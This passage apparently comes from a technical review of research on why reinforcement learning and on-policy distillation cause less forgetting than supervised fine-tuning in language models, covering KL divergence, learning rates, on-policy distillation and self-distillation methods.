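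Chen and colleagues also checked whether KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was only 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. The correlation is low partly because values from different tasks are hard to compare. GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in the Llama model with no loss, while SFT on the Qwen model's own successes in general knowledge produced a divergence of only 3.0 and a loss of 14 points. But even within the general-knowledge task, ordinary SFT produced in both models a larger divergence and a smaller loss than SFT on the model's own successes. In these results, KL divergence separates RL from SFT well but is much less reliable for ranking two kinds of SFT.

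### A rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, reported the same difference at about the same time but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images and text, on seven tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points from each task's best level with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On science questions, the first task, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. But GRPO did not learn every task as well as SFT did. On questions about medical images, final accuracy was 62.2% with SFT and 41.3% with GRPO.

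Lai and colleagues suggest that this happens because RL is selective, though they call this an interpretation of their results, not a proof. GRPO learns nothing from a question whose responses all get the same score, so it doesn't update the model on questions it has already mastered or has no chance of answering. SFT pulls the model towards the demonstration in both cases, and these unnecessary changes may disturb old knowledge. They also tested whether the KL penalty or written reasoning could explain the result. Removing the KL penalty lowered average accuracy only from 60.0% to 59.5%, although training became unstable. Removing written reasoning gave 59.4%.

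In experiments by Chen and colleagues, REINFORCE without a baseline caused little forgetting, even though it keeps reinforcing answers to questions the model has mastered. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way gained 11.9 points on Countdown and lost nothing elsewhere, while with SFT it gained 10.4 and lost 29.2. SFT on the model's own successes caused heavy forgetting, even though it leaves out every question the model failed in all its attempts. Neither kind of selectivity seems enough to explain the difference, though both could contribute.

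One of the experiments by Lai and colleagues also fits their explanation poorly. They removed questions that the model never solved before training, which should contribute almost nothing useful if their explanation is right. Forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, and average accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.5%. Presumably the model would have learned to solve some of those questions during training, which the researchers acknowledge can happen.

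### Harder tasks and learning rates

RL's resistance to forgetting has limits. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier tests were too easy, because many of the datasets were older than the models, which might have seen similar data in pre-training. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. The table compares the model's average accuracy on the tasks, measured just after it learned each one, with its average accuracy after all five.

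| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a later variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |

RL still forgot less than SFT, but a loss of 11 to 14 points is far from negligible. The KL penalty helped here, though Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across three model sizes. They argue that the penalty measures the wrong thing. It limits how far the model moves on new prompts, whereas forgetting depends on how far it moves on old ones. They prove that the expected reward on an old task changes by at most

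B √(H D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of a response and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With a right-or-wrong reward and 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token guarantees a loss of no more than about 22 points. The divergence on new prompts is a good substitute only if the new task resembles the old one, which may be why it predicted forgetting better in some experiments than in others.

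A more serious challenge is that on-policy sampling may not be the cause at all. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) had a Llama model with 1 billion parameters learn from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which supplied probabilities for every token, and varied only which of the two wrote the text. This avoided comparing SFT with RL, which differ in many other ways. The best accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did. Forgetting depended far more on the size of the updates than on the source of the text. Whichever model wrote it, performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001 and dropped by 11 to 14 points at 0.00005.

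Learning rate might therefore explain some earlier results, such as those of Lai and colleagues, who used a rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL. It is a less likely explanation for the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who tried many rates for both methods. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in SFT on a model's own successes, but the model then learned the new task less well, even with more training.

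The two sets of findings may also be compatible. In distillation, the teacher sets the target whether the teacher or the student writes the text. Replacing SFT with RL changes the target from one demonstrator's answers to the correct answers the model already favours. On this reading, sampling from the model reduces forgetting by selecting a target close to the model's current behaviour, and does little to prevent it when a teacher has fixed the target. Nobody has yet tested this directly in language models.

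### A teacher for every token

In on-policy distillation, as described earlier, a teacher scores every token of the student's own response. In the version by Thinking Machines Lab, the objective is to minimise the divergence from the teacher at every point in the student's response:

minimise E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_T(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ], with y sampled from π

π_T is the teacher, which can score a whole response in a single pass. As in DAgger, the teacher judges situations that the learner has reached by itself. The method scores each token separately and ignores its effect on later tokens. It can therefore use unfinished responses, whereas a right-or-wrong reward can't be computed until the response contains an answer.

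The Qwen results described earlier, where distillation beat RL with a tenth of the GPU hours, led Thinking Machines Lab to run its own comparison. After SFT on 400,000 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts. By extrapolation, reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken about 2 million prompts. Distillation used about a ninth of the computation SFT would have needed if the SFT responses already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to generate them.

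In another experiment, the teacher was a copy of the student that had already learned mathematics by RL. Distillation brought the student to the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than RL and with 50 to 100 times less computation. Most of the computation in RL had gone into finding a good strategy, which the student could then learn quickly.

The method can also restore abilities that SFT has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the trained model using ordinary chat prompts.

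| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The distillation prompts had nothing to do with the documents, yet the model kept its new knowledge and even answered more company questions correctly.

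On-policy distillation shares a weakness with RL, in that the student may be slow to learn something it almost never writes. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 under the student and 0.9 under the teacher, and one other token has the remaining probability. The divergence above, which puts the student first, pushes the first token's logit up by only about 0.009. Putting the teacher first pushes it up by 0.899. Piskorz and colleagues found that putting the teacher first worked well whoever wrote the text, while putting the student first was much more sensitive to both the text and the learning rate.

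The same weakness can be useful. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students switched to Spanish almost completely, except for those that both wrote their own text and used the student-first divergence, which mostly stayed in English. The researchers suggest that the teacher still gave reasonable probability to English continuations after an English beginning, so the student could keep the divergence low without changing language.

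A teacher with a higher benchmark score does not guarantee success either. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success: the teacher and student must have compatible patterns of reasoning, and the teacher must have abilities that the student has not already encountered in training.

### A model as its own teacher

On-policy distillation usually needs a better model to act as the teacher, and RL needs a reward. A developer who has only demonstrations may have neither. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the question and a demonstration, while the student's contains only the question. The student generates a response, and the teacher scores it token by token.

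The demonstration influences the training, but the model isn't trained to copy its text. The teacher can use the demonstration's content while keeping much of the model's usual wording, so the target should be closer to the starting model than the demonstration is. In tests on new skills and new knowledge, the method learned the new task better than SFT and forgot substantially less. A single model could also learn several skills in sequence without getting worse at earlier ones. The method presumably depends on the model's ability to use a demonstration in its prompt, which weak models do less well.

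Other versions give the teacher different information. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes one version in which the teacher sees the correct solution to a mathematics problem, and another, SDPO, in which it sees feedback such as the error messages from a failed program. An error message contains far more information than a score of 0, and SDPO turns it into feedback on each token. Self-distillation can also be used for purposes other than teaching a new skill. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), an experiment used it to shorten Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's reasoning while preserving the model's performance, without a task reward.

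A simpler option keeps ordinary SFT for the new task and adds some of the model's own text. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the model answer prompts from earlier tasks just before each new stage of training, scores the answers and mixes the best ones into the new data. The model already assigns these answers high probability, so training on them changes it little at first. If the new demonstrations start to make the answers less likely, training on them counteracts that change. The developer has to keep the old prompts and a way to score the answers, but not the old demonstrations.
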